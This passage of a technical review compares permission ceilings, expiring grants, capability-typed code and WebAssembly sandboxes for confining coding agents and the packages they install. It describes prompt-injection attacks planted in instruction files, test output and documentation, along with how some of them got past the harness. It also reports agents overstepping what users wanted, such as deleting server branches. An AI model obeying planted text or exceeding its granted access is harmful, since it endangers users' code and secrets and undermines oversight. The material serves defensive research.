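| One fixed list of forbidden paths and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy made for the task, shared by all four agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
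| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the planted actions were normal for a software project, so nobody would think to forbid them. Such lists also fail to block commands they do forbid. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found 69% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

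The third condition is the fairest comparison with CapScope, since its policy also comes from the user's request before the agents read anything. But all four agents share that policy, so it has to allow whatever any of them needs. The patcher must edit source code, so the runner can too, and the runner is the agent that reads the poisoned test output.

The models were no more cautious under CapScope. They still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness stopped nearly all of these attempts. In 27 of those runs the agents tried more than once, which partly explains the longer running time.

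All three successful attacks came through the instruction file, which the harness loads automatically. In some cases, a sub-agent had broader permission than its job required, such as access to a folder when it needed one file. In others, the planted text influenced how the orchestrator described a subtask, so the sub-agent received the permission the attacker wanted. In both cases the permissions stay within the ceiling, so a tight ceiling limits the damage even when delegation goes wrong.

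CapScope also failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the prediction had left out write access to the source code. In another two, the runner found the right fix but the patcher never received it. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time.

A drop from 33 to 3 is too large to be chance, but the evidence comes from only one model, qwen3.5-flash, and 25 combinations of task and hiding place. None of the tasks involved adding a dependency, and Bouras and colleagues expect missing permissions to be more common in larger jobs.

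### Authority that outlives its reason

CapScope's ceiling stays the same for the whole session, even if the agent needs some of the permissions it allows for only a minute. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title to mean temporary access that remains available after the reason for it has ended. Rashidi groups this with other security failures in which a system checks a permission once and trusts it forever.

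Researchers have paid little attention to the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permissions but almost no ways to revoke them or let them expire.

Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, uses a task contract written before the agent starts. The contract has four parts: what the agent can use at first, which further grants it may request, which events end those grants, and what is always forbidden.

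In the paper's main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. To use the second file, it goes through a fixed sequence:

1. The agent requests access. PORTICO compares the request with the rules in the contract. The request can select one of these rules, but it cannot create a new one.
2. If a rule matches, PORTICO issues a handle at the agent's next turn. A handle is an opaque reference that works for one resource, one kind of access and one grant. The request itself does not open the file.
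3. The agent reads and edits the file through its handles.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO closes the grant. The handles disappear from the agent's options, and PORTICO rejects any attempt to reuse them.

Only trusted sources can report the event that ends a grant. These include a test run that PORTICO started, the program that manages the workflow, and an authenticated person. If the model writes that it has finished a subtask, PORTICO only logs the statement.

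Claude Code already has a limited form of closure. According to *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a study of coding agents' configuration files, a skill can approve certain tools in advance, and Claude Code clears this approval when the user sends their next message.

To test closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that issued the same grants at the same moments but never ended them. In ten runs, the agent tried to read a file again after its reason for access had ended. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the copy allowed all ten. In six scripted cases, the agent tried to write through an old handle. The copy carried out all six forbidden writes and PORTICO carried out none. Six further cases with a live model, covering file changes, git and network connections, gave the same result.

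These samples are small, and the copy was bound to fail because it had no way to end a grant. The tests therefore show that PORTICO's closure works as designed, but not how often a real agent would misuse leftover access.

The contracts are a larger limitation. People wrote them by hand, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long this took. In most of the tests, the same contract also determined what counted as a violation, so PORTICO's record of no violations is unsurprising. If a contract had wrongly allowed a file, reading that file would have counted as correct behavior. Rashidi finds the same gap in every enforcement system in the survey. They all assume an honest policy author, and none addresses mistakes in the policy.

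Ending access also prevents some tasks from being completed. On a set of 37 coding tasks, run five times each, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist. When the agent could not request anything beyond its initial access, it completed only about a fifth of the runs. In one group of tests on real Python projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while a version without closure succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended a grant too early and gave the agent no way to renew it.

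### A grant to install one package

The invoice job shows how the two designs would handle a new dependency. The owner's request, "Add PDF invoices", does not name a package, and the agent has not chosen one when CapScope sets its ceiling. CapScope could allow every command that begins with `npm install`, but then the agent could install anything in the registry. It is safer to leave installation out of the ceiling and ask the owner once the agent has found a package, here called `pdf-maker`.

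In CapScope, a permission covers any command that begins with the approved words, so approval of `npm install pdf-maker` would also cover the same command with a second package name at the end. For this job, the harness should match the whole command, including an exact version. *Scanning the Harness* found that 9.8% of the agent setups it examined named a package for an MCP server without specifying an exact version, so the same setting could fetch different code from one day to the next.

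The orchestrator can then divide the work. One sub-agent reads the package's documentation and has no write access. Another may run the single install command, a third may edit the invoice code, and a fourth may run the tests. If the documentation contains a planted notice about changing the login code, the first sub-agent cannot act on it. But it could still repeat the notice in its report to the orchestrator and so influence later steps, much as the planted text in the instruction file did.

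Under CapScope, the install permission could remain usable until the session ends. With PORTICO, it could end as soon as it had done its job:

1. The owner writes a contract that gives the agent access to the invoice code and the tests. One rule allows the installation of `pdf-maker` at an exact version, and the contract forbids all other changes to dependencies.
2. The agent requests the installation. The request matches the rule, so PORTICO issues a handle for the next turn.
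3. The agent uses the handle. npm downloads the 31 packages and writes the lockfile.
4. The harness confirms that npm has written the lockfile, and PORTICO closes the grant.
5. Later, a test prints a message telling the agent to install `pdf-maker-fonts`. The old handle no longer works, and a new request matches no rule, so PORTICO refuses.

If the native package then fails to compile, the agent may have to run the installation again, which requires a trusted event or the owner to open a new grant. The owner could avoid this interruption by ending the grant after compilation instead, but the grant would then stay open longer.

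Ending the grant does not remove the 31 packages. A follow-up paper, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), proposes checking an approval again when a change becomes permanent. The paper examines 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had already fixed. In 12, the approval had never covered the action the agent took. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as somebody rewriting the approved script.

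In one of the paper's tests, an agent lost its approval to publish a bug fix to a production branch. A service that checked only whether the code had changed applied all 12 of the unapproved updates, while one that rechecked the approval applied none. For the invoice job, the harness would check the version and hash of `pdf-maker` against the approval immediately before npm installs it. After the install, the owner can only remove the package and look for damage.

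### When needs emerge during the task

Contracts and ceilings work best when somebody can predict what the task will need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes least privilege for agents as a scope that changes with the task and that an agent can widen only with explicit authorization. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) suggest doing this by giving the agent a limited budget that it uses up as it gains extra access.

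The motivating example is a coding assistant that has to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository, which takes two read-only tools. A common type of GitHub token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would be safer, but it wouldn't let the assistant change code when the user asked for that.

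Under elastic least privilege, the agent permanently holds a small baseline of access and can request more within an envelope the owner sets. Each extra permission is a lease that expires after a set time, unless the agent gives it up sooner. A ceiling above the envelope always rules out dangerous combinations. The main one is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside, since an agent with all three could follow instructions planted in the input and leak secrets.

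The cost per minute of the extra access is

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where each w is the power of one permission, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. Each h starts at 1 and grows if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three dangerous properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The ceiling forbids the third.

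Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repairs a failing build in a public repository. The agent reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then adds write access for another six at 14 units a minute, and gives up both permissions when it finishes. This uses 93 units. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second example, the agent reads planted instructions to collect private code and publish it. It gets read access to eight private repositories before it has too few units left for another, but the ceiling blocks the pull request that would have published their contents.

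The dangerous properties stay with a session even after a lease ends, because the agent may remember what it read. In the invoice job, the agent reads documentation by strangers and may connect to the npm registry, and code could use that connection to send data out. So under this rule, the same session could never open the customer database. The agent would have to test its invoices with invented customers, which is good practice anyway. Other legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public project, would need an exception from the owner.

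The examples come from a simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. Nobody has tested the full design with real agents, which might ignore the costs or save budget by leaving work unfinished. Some evidence suggests that training can help. Tu and Tu penalized a small model for using more access than a task needed. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts with excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the model also completed more tasks. But this was the best of three training runs, and the researchers generated the tasks themselves.

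A budget also limits how much access an agent has and for how long, but a package can steal a key in less than a second. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding access whose misuse cannot be undone, or requiring approval for it every time.

### What an approved command can do

All three designs control which actions an agent may take, but not what a program's code does once an action starts it. CapScope and PORTICO can decide whether the agent may run `npm install` or `npm test`. If they allow it, the 31 packages run with whatever access the operating system gives the process.

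Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, make the problem precise. They write Req(a) for the effects that an action a requests and Eff(S, a) for the effects it really has when the system is in state S. Let P be the agent's current permissions and B the fixed limit that the user set. Their security proof depends on the chain

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. A harness can enforce the second and third links. The first holds only if a program does no more than its command appears to request, and `npm test` gives no such assurance. The command appears to request a test run, but its real effects include everything the imported packages do.

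Adding a dependency makes this worse without changing any permission. Suppose the owner allows `npm test` and the agent then installs `pdf-maker`. The same command now runs code from 31 more packages. Zhang and Zhang argue that a change like this can make an old grant stale, so the harness should check whether the grant still applies before the next action. They have not measured how often such changes happen or how many extra approvals the rule would require.

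CapScope's own example, the test file with the false notice about a signing key, has this weakness. CapScope stops the runner from replacing the key by denying it write access. But the test file is also code, and it could replace the key itself while the tests run. The harness would detect only an approved test command. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an allowed test command executes the project's code and that CapScope still needs a sandbox around it. The sandbox must also protect secrets, because CapScope lets commands such as `grep` read files outside an agent's approved folders.

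The harness could use the same permissions to set up a Sandlock sandbox for each command. The sub-agent that runs the invoice tests has no permission to edit source code, so its commands could run with the shop's code read-only and the network off. A malicious test then couldn't change the login code, either directly or through instructions to the sub-agent. None of these papers tests this combination.

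### Does it matter that these are not strict capabilities?

Bouras and colleagues describe CapScope as a reference monitor, a trusted component that checks each request, and not as an object-capability system. The model still requests files and commands by name, and the harness checks its table to see whether that agent may use them. PORTICO is also a reference monitor, but its handles are closer to strict capabilities because each one identifies a resource and permits its use.

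For the model's own tool calls, this difference is fairly small. CapScope accepts any permission that matches a request, whatever its original purpose. If one agent may edit both `package.json` and the invoice code, planted text can make it misuse its permission to edit `package.json` while it is working on the invoice code, which is a confused deputy problem. Strict capabilities would not remove this risk, because the model would still choose which reference to use, and planted text could influence that choice. The improvement in the 300 runs came from giving each agent fewer permissions, which a table of names can also do.

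Names leave more room for technical mistakes, because CapScope has to interpret every path and shell command as the operating system does, and an attacker could exploit any difference. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes giving sub-agents signed tokens that carry a permission and its limits, so a sub-agent doesn't get access just because a more powerful agent started it. However, an agent might copy a token into a message, whereas CapScope keeps its table where the model can't read it.

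The difference matters much more once a program starts. An object-capability system could also limit the PDF package to the three capabilities it needs. CapScope cannot do this, because its permissions exist only in the harness's table and have no effect on the code that `npm test` runs. TACIT (the Scala system by Odersky and colleagues) and CaMeL (a design tested on web and email agents) apply their limits to the program that the model writes.

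## Can generated code and fetched components run with only what they are handed?

An agent that uses TACIT writes a short Scala 3 program instead of requesting file reads and network calls one at a time. The compiler checks which capabilities the program uses before it runs. If the program passes, TACIT executes it and returns the output. TACIT is an MCP server that accepts the Scala code as an ordinary tool call, so Claude Code, Copilot and similar products can use it without changes.

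TACIT uses capabilities in the strict sense, meaning that a program can reach a file only through an object that represents it. Scala 3's experimental capture checking feature can also record these objects in types. If a function writes to the file `f`, its type lists `f`. A function with an empty list is pure, so it can calculate but cannot access a file, start a program or contact a server. Odersky and colleagues chose types because the compiler's check holds for every input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried.

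### Access that ends with the block

Suppose the agent needs the text of an invoice template:

```scala
val template = requestFileSystem("/shop/templates") {
  access("/shop/templates/invoice.html").read()
}
```

`requestFileSystem` creates a capability for one folder, lends it to the code between the braces and invalidates it when that code ends. The template's text can leave the block because it is only data. The next version tries to keep the access itself:

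```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/shop/templates") {
  () => access("/shop/templates/invoice.html").read()
}
```

This block returns a function that would read the file whenever someone called it. The function holds the folder capability, so its type must list that capability. The compiler rejects the program because the capability doesn't exist outside the block. Access ends automatically when the block finishes, whereas with Miller's forwarder someone has to switch it off. The compiler has also already ruled out leftover copies.

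TACIT checks that each path lies inside the folder only at run time, not through types. The agent's own code also names the folder, so the owner has to set limits in TACIT's library on which folders that code may name. Giving the agent ready-made objects is safer. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that compares contracts receives a document database and one output file, and cannot open anything else.

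### Classified data

A coding agent sends much of what it reads to its model, which usually runs on another company's servers. A sandbox cannot prevent this if the agent may read a private file and must contact the model. TACIT instead wraps the contents of any file that the owner has marked as classified:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val order = readClassified("/shop/orders/1041.txt")
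  val size = order.map(text => text.length)
  order.map(text => access("/shop/public/copy.txt").write(text))
}
```

`map` applies a function to the hidden text and accepts only pure functions. The compiler allows the line that measures the text, and the result stays wrapped. It rejects the last line because that line's function uses the folder capability. If the agent prints `size`, the owner sees the number in the terminal but the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. For tasks such as summarizing a complaint, the agent's code can pass the wrapped text to a separate model the owner trusts, and the answer comes back wrapped.

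In the web shop, a pure PDF function could turn an order into an invoice inside `map` without any access to files. The compiler also tracks changes to stored variables, so the function couldn't save one customer's address and leak it in the next customer's invoice. Under Lampson's rules, preventing that leak required a fresh copy of the package for every invoice. The function could still send signals through its running time, which TACIT is not designed to prevent.

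### How well agents worked under these rules

Odersky and colleagues had agents work on a Scala project that contained a folder of API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, for 120 trials per model. In 11 further trials, the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have a right to them. The table shows how many trials ended without a secret in the agent's output.

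| Model | Type of attack | With classified data | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planted instructions | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Requests from the user | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Planted instructions | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Requests from the user | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The perfect scores are unsurprising because the agent never receives the secrets as readable text. The agents could still work, which is more informative. With classified data, Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0%, compared with 83.3% and 88.3% without it. Sonnet's gain may come from the test setup, since without the protection it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user. None of the attacks came from a library's code.

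The agents did about as well writing Scala as using ordinary tools. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax fixed 41.7% through TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five issues. In simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT. They had to retry at most 8% of their programs, usually once or twice.

### CaMeL, the earlier design

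CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) puts the limits on data instead of code. One model turns the user's request into a plan, written in a small subset of Python. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts details from untrusted text, such as an address from an email. A custom interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its origin and permitted recipients, and checks these labels before every tool call. Text planted in the email can change the extracted address but not the plan.

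CaMeL's designers call the labels capabilities, but they use the word loosely, since a label restricts what the program may do with a value and doesn't give access to anything. The labels can stop some leaks that a sandbox would allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a planted instruction could still make an agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because of where its contents came from.

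Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT's results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, with those published for CaMeL. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a model from 2025, one of 963 attacks succeeded against each system. The table shows how many tasks that model completed.

| Type of task | CaMeL | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Email, calendar and files | 81.4% | 52.9% |
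| Slack messages | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable, but that overstates their similarity in the second and third rows. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other model they tested, the systems were within nine points of each other on the first three types of task. In TACIT's one failure, which was mild, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review that recommended another.

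Later work criticized CaMeL's language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes replacing the Python subset with a language designed for security, partly because Python programs can inspect and change themselves while running. Odersky and colleagues add that values lose their labels once they enter a model's conversation as text, and that CaMeL's subset doesn't let programs define their own functions. Since packages consist mostly of functions, an ordinary package cannot run inside the interpreter. The plan could call one only as an outside tool, whose code the interpreter doesn't control.

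### Which libraries can TACIT's code use?

TACIT compiles the agent's code in safe mode, which bans features that would let code lose track of a capability, such as unchecked type conversions. These bans would achieve little if the code could call a library that opens files by itself, so safe mode allows a library only if it follows the same rules or a programmer has vouched for it with the annotation `@assumeSafe`.

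This shuts out most existing software. Scala programs can normally use Java libraries, including those that produce PDFs, but safe mode blocks them until somebody vouches for them. It even blocks Scala's ordinary global print functions.

Vouching works for small pieces of code. The paper's example is a cache that stores a function's earlier results in a variable, which safe mode would normally forbid. It is only a few lines long, so a programmer can check that it does nothing else. A whole PDF library would need the kind of review that nobody gives the 31 packages today, and one missed line could let a supposedly pure function leak data. An agent that can edit the library's source could also add the annotation itself, much as it can approve its own install scripts in npm.

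The owner could instead put an ordinary library behind a small interface and give the agent's code only that interface. This limits what the agent can request, but the library itself can still access everything TACIT's process can.

TACIT can also start other programs from an approved list, and the example in its documentation runs `pip install`. The compiler's guarantee does not cover these programs once they start. An agent could install all 31 npm packages this way without changing them, but only an operating-system sandbox would confine them. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding one.

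### Could an agent port the packages?

An agent could try rewriting the PDF package in safe Scala, though Odersky and colleagues did not test agents on porting a whole package.

This would be easier than converting the package for Capsicum, because the compiler immediately reports any overlooked line that opens a font by name. The agent could also port less code by replacing the text-padding helper with one line and leaving out PDF features the shop doesn't use.

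The compiler cannot check whether the invoices are correct, so the port would need thorough tests. The agent would also have to read a lot of source code written by strangers, which could contain planted instructions. If the original prints an attacker's bank account number on invoices, a faithful port will do the same. Each new release would require more work, as with a Capsicum conversion, and tools that look for vulnerable packages by name and version would not recognize the port.

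### Code that can call only what it imports

Another approach is WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that C++, Rust, Go and many other languages can compile to. A module can calculate and use its own block of memory, but it has no instruction for opening a file or contacting a server. To do either, it has to import a function from the host, the program that runs it. The module can import only the functions the host provides, and it cannot forge others.

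WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of such functions for files, network connections, clocks and similar resources. For files, the host gives the module folders that it has already opened, much as Capsicum does. A component adds a typed description of everything the code imports and exports, so parts written in different languages can work together without sharing memory. The description for an invoice component could look like this:

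```wit
package shop:invoices;

world invoice-maker {
  import read-template: func(name: string) -> string;
  export make-pdf: func(order: string) -> list<u8>;
}
```

The component can request a template by name and return the bytes of a finished PDF. It imports nothing else, so it cannot open files, and the shop saves the PDF. A reviewer can see these limits from the description without reading the component's code.

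### Wassette

Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) presents a runtime that lets agents fetch components and use them as tools. Wassette is an MCP server, so it works with agents such as Claude Code and Copilot. A component arrives in these steps:

1. The agent calls the tool `load-component` with an address in an OCI registry, a type of store that developers also use for container images.
2. Copilot, the agent in Microsoft's example, shows the address to the user, who confirms it.
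3. Wassette downloads the component and offers its functions to the agent. At this point the component has no access to files, the network or environment variables.
4. If the component needs a website, the agent requests permission for that host and the user confirms again.

Wassette stores the permissions of each component in a policy file. For a PDF component that opens its own files, the policy could be:

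```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "PDF invoices"
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
      - uri: "fs://shop/templates/**"
        access: ["read"]
      - uri: "fs://shop/fonts/**"
        access: ["read"]
      - uri: "fs://shop/invoices/**"
        access: ["write"]
```

These are the three capabilities that the invoice job needs. The owner can withdraw each one later or reset the component to no access.

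Network permissions are coarser because they cover a whole host. An example policy in Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* allows connections to `api.openai.com`. A malicious component with that permission could upload files to an attacker's account there, as in the attack on Cowork. The addresses in Microsoft's examples also end in `latest` instead of an exact version.

A larger weakness is that the agent holds the tools for granting permissions. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* recommends asking the agent in plain language to grant access. An agent that has read planted text could call the same tools, and only the user's confirmation would stop it. A more cautious owner could disable these tools in the agent's settings and grant access from the command line. wasmCloud, another system for running components, treats linking a component to its capabilities as a privileged step.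 Companies often reserve this step for the team that runs their servers, according to CNCF's *wasmCloud Self-assessment*.

Wassette cannot run npm packages as they are, and even plain WebAssembly modules need adapting because they lack a component's typed interface. Developers also have to rewrite existing MCP servers. Microsoft calls porting the biggest barrier to adoption and has been exploring AI tools to reduce the work. The project is still at an early stage. Gitpedia's *Wassette*, a copy of the project's page from June 2026, warns that the software is not ready for production.

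### What the proofs about skills cover

Agents also fetch skills (instructions and scripts), and two papers from 2026 try to prove that a skill stays within the capabilities its author declares. Both papers use "capability" to mean a category of action, such as reading files, rather than an unforgeable reference.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents a scanner called SkillFortify. It distinguishes eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and shell commands, and four levels of access: none, read, write and admin. The scanner infers the levels from the skill's text without running it. For example, a web address counts as read access to the network. If I(r) is the inferred level for resource r and D(r) is the declared one, a skill passes when

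I(r) ≤ D(r) for every resource r.

Bhardwaj proves that a skill passing SkillFortify's check never exceeds its declared levels, assuming that the inferred levels cover everything the skill can do. But SkillFortify looks for recognizable patterns, so it can miss a script that assembles a web address while running. A second theorem covers skills at run time, but it requires a sandbox that Bhardwaj leaves for future work.

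On 540 generated skills, SkillFortify flagged 250 of the 270 malicious ones and none of the harmless ones. It would probably raise more false alarms on real skills, which often run programs and use the network for good reasons. The access levels are also too broad for the invoice job, because read access to files includes SSH keys as well as fonts. A skill that runs `npm install` could pass by declaring write access to the shell, and the proof would not cover the 31 packages it installs.

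Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the model as a possible attacker and combines three checks:

- An analyzer lists every effect that the skill's scripts could have and compares the list with the declaration.
- A type check rejects any tool call that needs an undeclared capability.
- A solver searches for sequences of tool calls that would break the rules, up to a fixed length. With ten declared capabilities and eight calls, there are 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million, because each call could also be an undeclared one.

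The author ships the resulting evidence with the skill, and the runtime rechecks it before use, so nobody has to trust the author. The guarantee depends on the runtime intercepting every tool call and on the analyzer never missing an effect. Metere assumes suitable analyzers exist for mainstream scripting languages. That assumption is optimistic for JavaScript, where Xu and Møller's analysis needed a runtime guard.

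Neither method tests whether a declaration is reasonable, so a malicious skill that declares access to files and the network can pass the checks and then use both.

### Running the invoice packages

The three designs for running code differ most in how much existing software they can use:

| Design | Which of the 31 packages run unchanged | What the native package needs |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | None in safe mode; all 31 as an outside program, without the compiler's guarantee | A rewrite in Scala, or a separate process in a sandbox |
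| CaMeL | None in the interpreter; all 31 behind a tool, without the interpreter's checks | A sandbox around that tool |
| WebAssembly component | Probably most of the helpers that only calculate, once a build tool has packed them into a component | Its source code compiled to WebAssembly, with new code to connect it to the other packages |

An agent can reuse the most existing code with WebAssembly, because build tools can bundle JavaScript and a small engine to run it into one component. Many of the roughly 23 packages that probably use no sensitive operations could keep their source unchanged, though some may rely on parts of Node.js that the engine lacks. The PDF package itself opens files through Node.js, so an agent would have to adapt it to use WASI or to accept file contents from the shop.

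If all 31 packages go into one component, they share its permissions, so the text-padding helper can read the templates too. The owner could put the font parser into a separate component with no imports, but somebody would have to define the interface between the two components. The live server would also need a WebAssembly runtime.

WebAssembly helps most with the native package. Hardened JavaScript cannot confine C++ code, and vouching for it in TACIT would not confine it either. If the code is compiled to WebAssembly, it can damage only its own component's memory, even if it writes past the end of a block. It can still return corrupted data to the PDF package, and a flaw in the runtime could let it escape. Some native packages contain instructions written for one type of processor or call the operating system directly, and an agent would have to replace those parts before the code would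 compile to WebAssembly.

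## What does containment cost, and who should approve exceptions?

Every way of confining the 31 invoice packages may make the agent fail because it can't reach something it needs, or slow it down. Confinement also takes human attention, because someone has to write the policy and respond when the agent asks for more access. Researchers have measured the failures and delays fairly directly, but most figures on human attention come from Anthropic, which sells one of the agents.

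### Tasks that fail for lack of access

A fair experiment would give the same agent the same tasks twice, once with access to package registries and once without. Nobody seems to have published one. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, come closest. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three policies:

- Open: the agent has administrator rights, a writable disk and the whole internet.
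- Ordinary user: the agent loses its administrator rights and keeps the rest.
- Strict: the agent can also reach only 205 listed domains, and can write only to its workspace and a few temporary and settings folders.

Every agent solved fewer tasks under the strict policy, losing between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Some of this was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something the policy forbids, such as installing a program in a system folder. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that drop came from removing administrator rights, which alone reduced success to 66.9%. The network and file limits lowered it by less than two more points. CapScope and TACIT also lowered their agents' success by only a few points.

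The 205 domains included the npm and PyPI registries, so these results don't show how agents would do without packages. They suggest that an allowlist that includes the usual registries disrupts agents' work fairly little, since network rules alone made only one of the 89 tasks impossible.

The losses were also predictable. Over 80% of the additional failures were on 32 tasks whose published solution stopped working under the strict policy, although another solution worked. The shop's owner could check for similar failures by running the existing build and tests in the sandbox before the agent starts.

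Agents without network access may lose less than expected. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, reviewed 683 offline runs on tasks that no agent had solved. Agents tried to use the network in 73 of them, mostly to install dependencies or run checks, but in 63 of those 73 a correct answer did not require the network. Documentation needs fewer packages than most programming, though, and an agent that can't install the PDF package has no way to test the invoices.

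Comparing agents online and offline is hard because many benchmarks use real software problems whose solutions are public. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 runs with network access. Of the scored runs that downloaded the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. In a simple comparison, the gain from copying would have looked like a benefit of internet access. The researchers discarded these results and blocked the network.

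Blocking all network access prevents agents from downloading packages. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) left the connection open so that agents could install packages, but switched off the search tool and told the agents not to use the internet. A proxy that allows only downloads from a package registry would have enforced most of that rule.

Installation is also a substantial job in itself. *HerAgent* (2026) presents a specialized agent and tests it on four benchmarks where the only task is to get a software project installed and running. The agent succeeded on 70% to 87% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. OpenHands, a general coding agent, succeeded on 46% in one of the benchmarks. These comparisons used older models such as GPT-4.1, and current ones probably do better. The benchmarks also don't measure how much everyday programming depends on installing something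 new.

### Time and money

The sandbox itself takes almost no time, about 5 milliseconds per command with Sandlock. Agents lose far more time looking for ways around a restriction. When Davidovich and colleagues compared successful runs by the same agent on the same task, those under the strict policy took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%, depending on the agent. Grok 4.5 had the largest increase, from about $46 to $123 for the 89 tasks, and also the smallest drop in success rate.

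The researchers read 200 runs of one agent on two tasks to find the source of the extra cost. Almost all of it came from workarounds, such as building a whole set of tools from source code because the usual installation failed.

The agents did not know about the policy, so they discovered each limit through an ordinary error message. Runs that hit the network block hit it 10.5 times on average. An agent that starts with a list of the hosts and folders it may use would probably waste fewer attempts, though the experiment did not test this. The harness could easily add such a list to the agent's standing instructions.

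### Writing the policy

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. For example, the policy for an ordinary web project in *Claude Code sandbox* (Reehals, 2026) blocks the home folder and then allows the project folder again. This also exposes the project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords, so the owner has to block that file separately. The owner needs a sandbox rule for this, because a permission rule that stops Claude's own reading tool from opening the file doesn't stop an install script.

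Reehals starts by allowing network access to two hosts and adds another only when an installation fails without it. For example, `git clone` fails if only `api.github.com` is allowed, because it contacts `github.com`. This keeps the list short, but each missing host interrupts somebody's work.

A model could write the access policy from the user's request, but requests are often vague, and the next one may need different access. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that by the next request the agent has read untrusted text, which could influence the new policy. Clearing the agent's memory before writing the new policy is safer but discards useful work.

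Some rules need little adjustment. Xu and Møller's guard, for example, was compatible with 98.2% of the projects they tested. Many people avoid adjusting rules by granting everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node.js program, which in practice allows anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

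### What 93%, 84% and 83% mean

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Users apparently do object when they have a proposal they can judge, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security.

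An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence of fatigue. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support a new default that replaces most prompts.

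Anthropic measured an 84% drop in permission prompts among its own staff after it added a sandbox to Claude Code. Commands inside the sandbox no longer needed approval, so the agent could keep working while its user did something else. This is evidence that a firm boundary can make an agent more useful as well as safer. But the figure does not measure finished tasks or prevented attacks. It also depends on how strict the sandbox is. This one let commands read almost the whole computer, and a stricter one would probably have led to more prompts.

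The 83% figure is the catch rate for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting branches on a server after a vague request to clean up. The reviewing model missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The model also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Because the 52 cases involved overeager agents, they are weak evidence of how often the reviewer would stop a malicious package.

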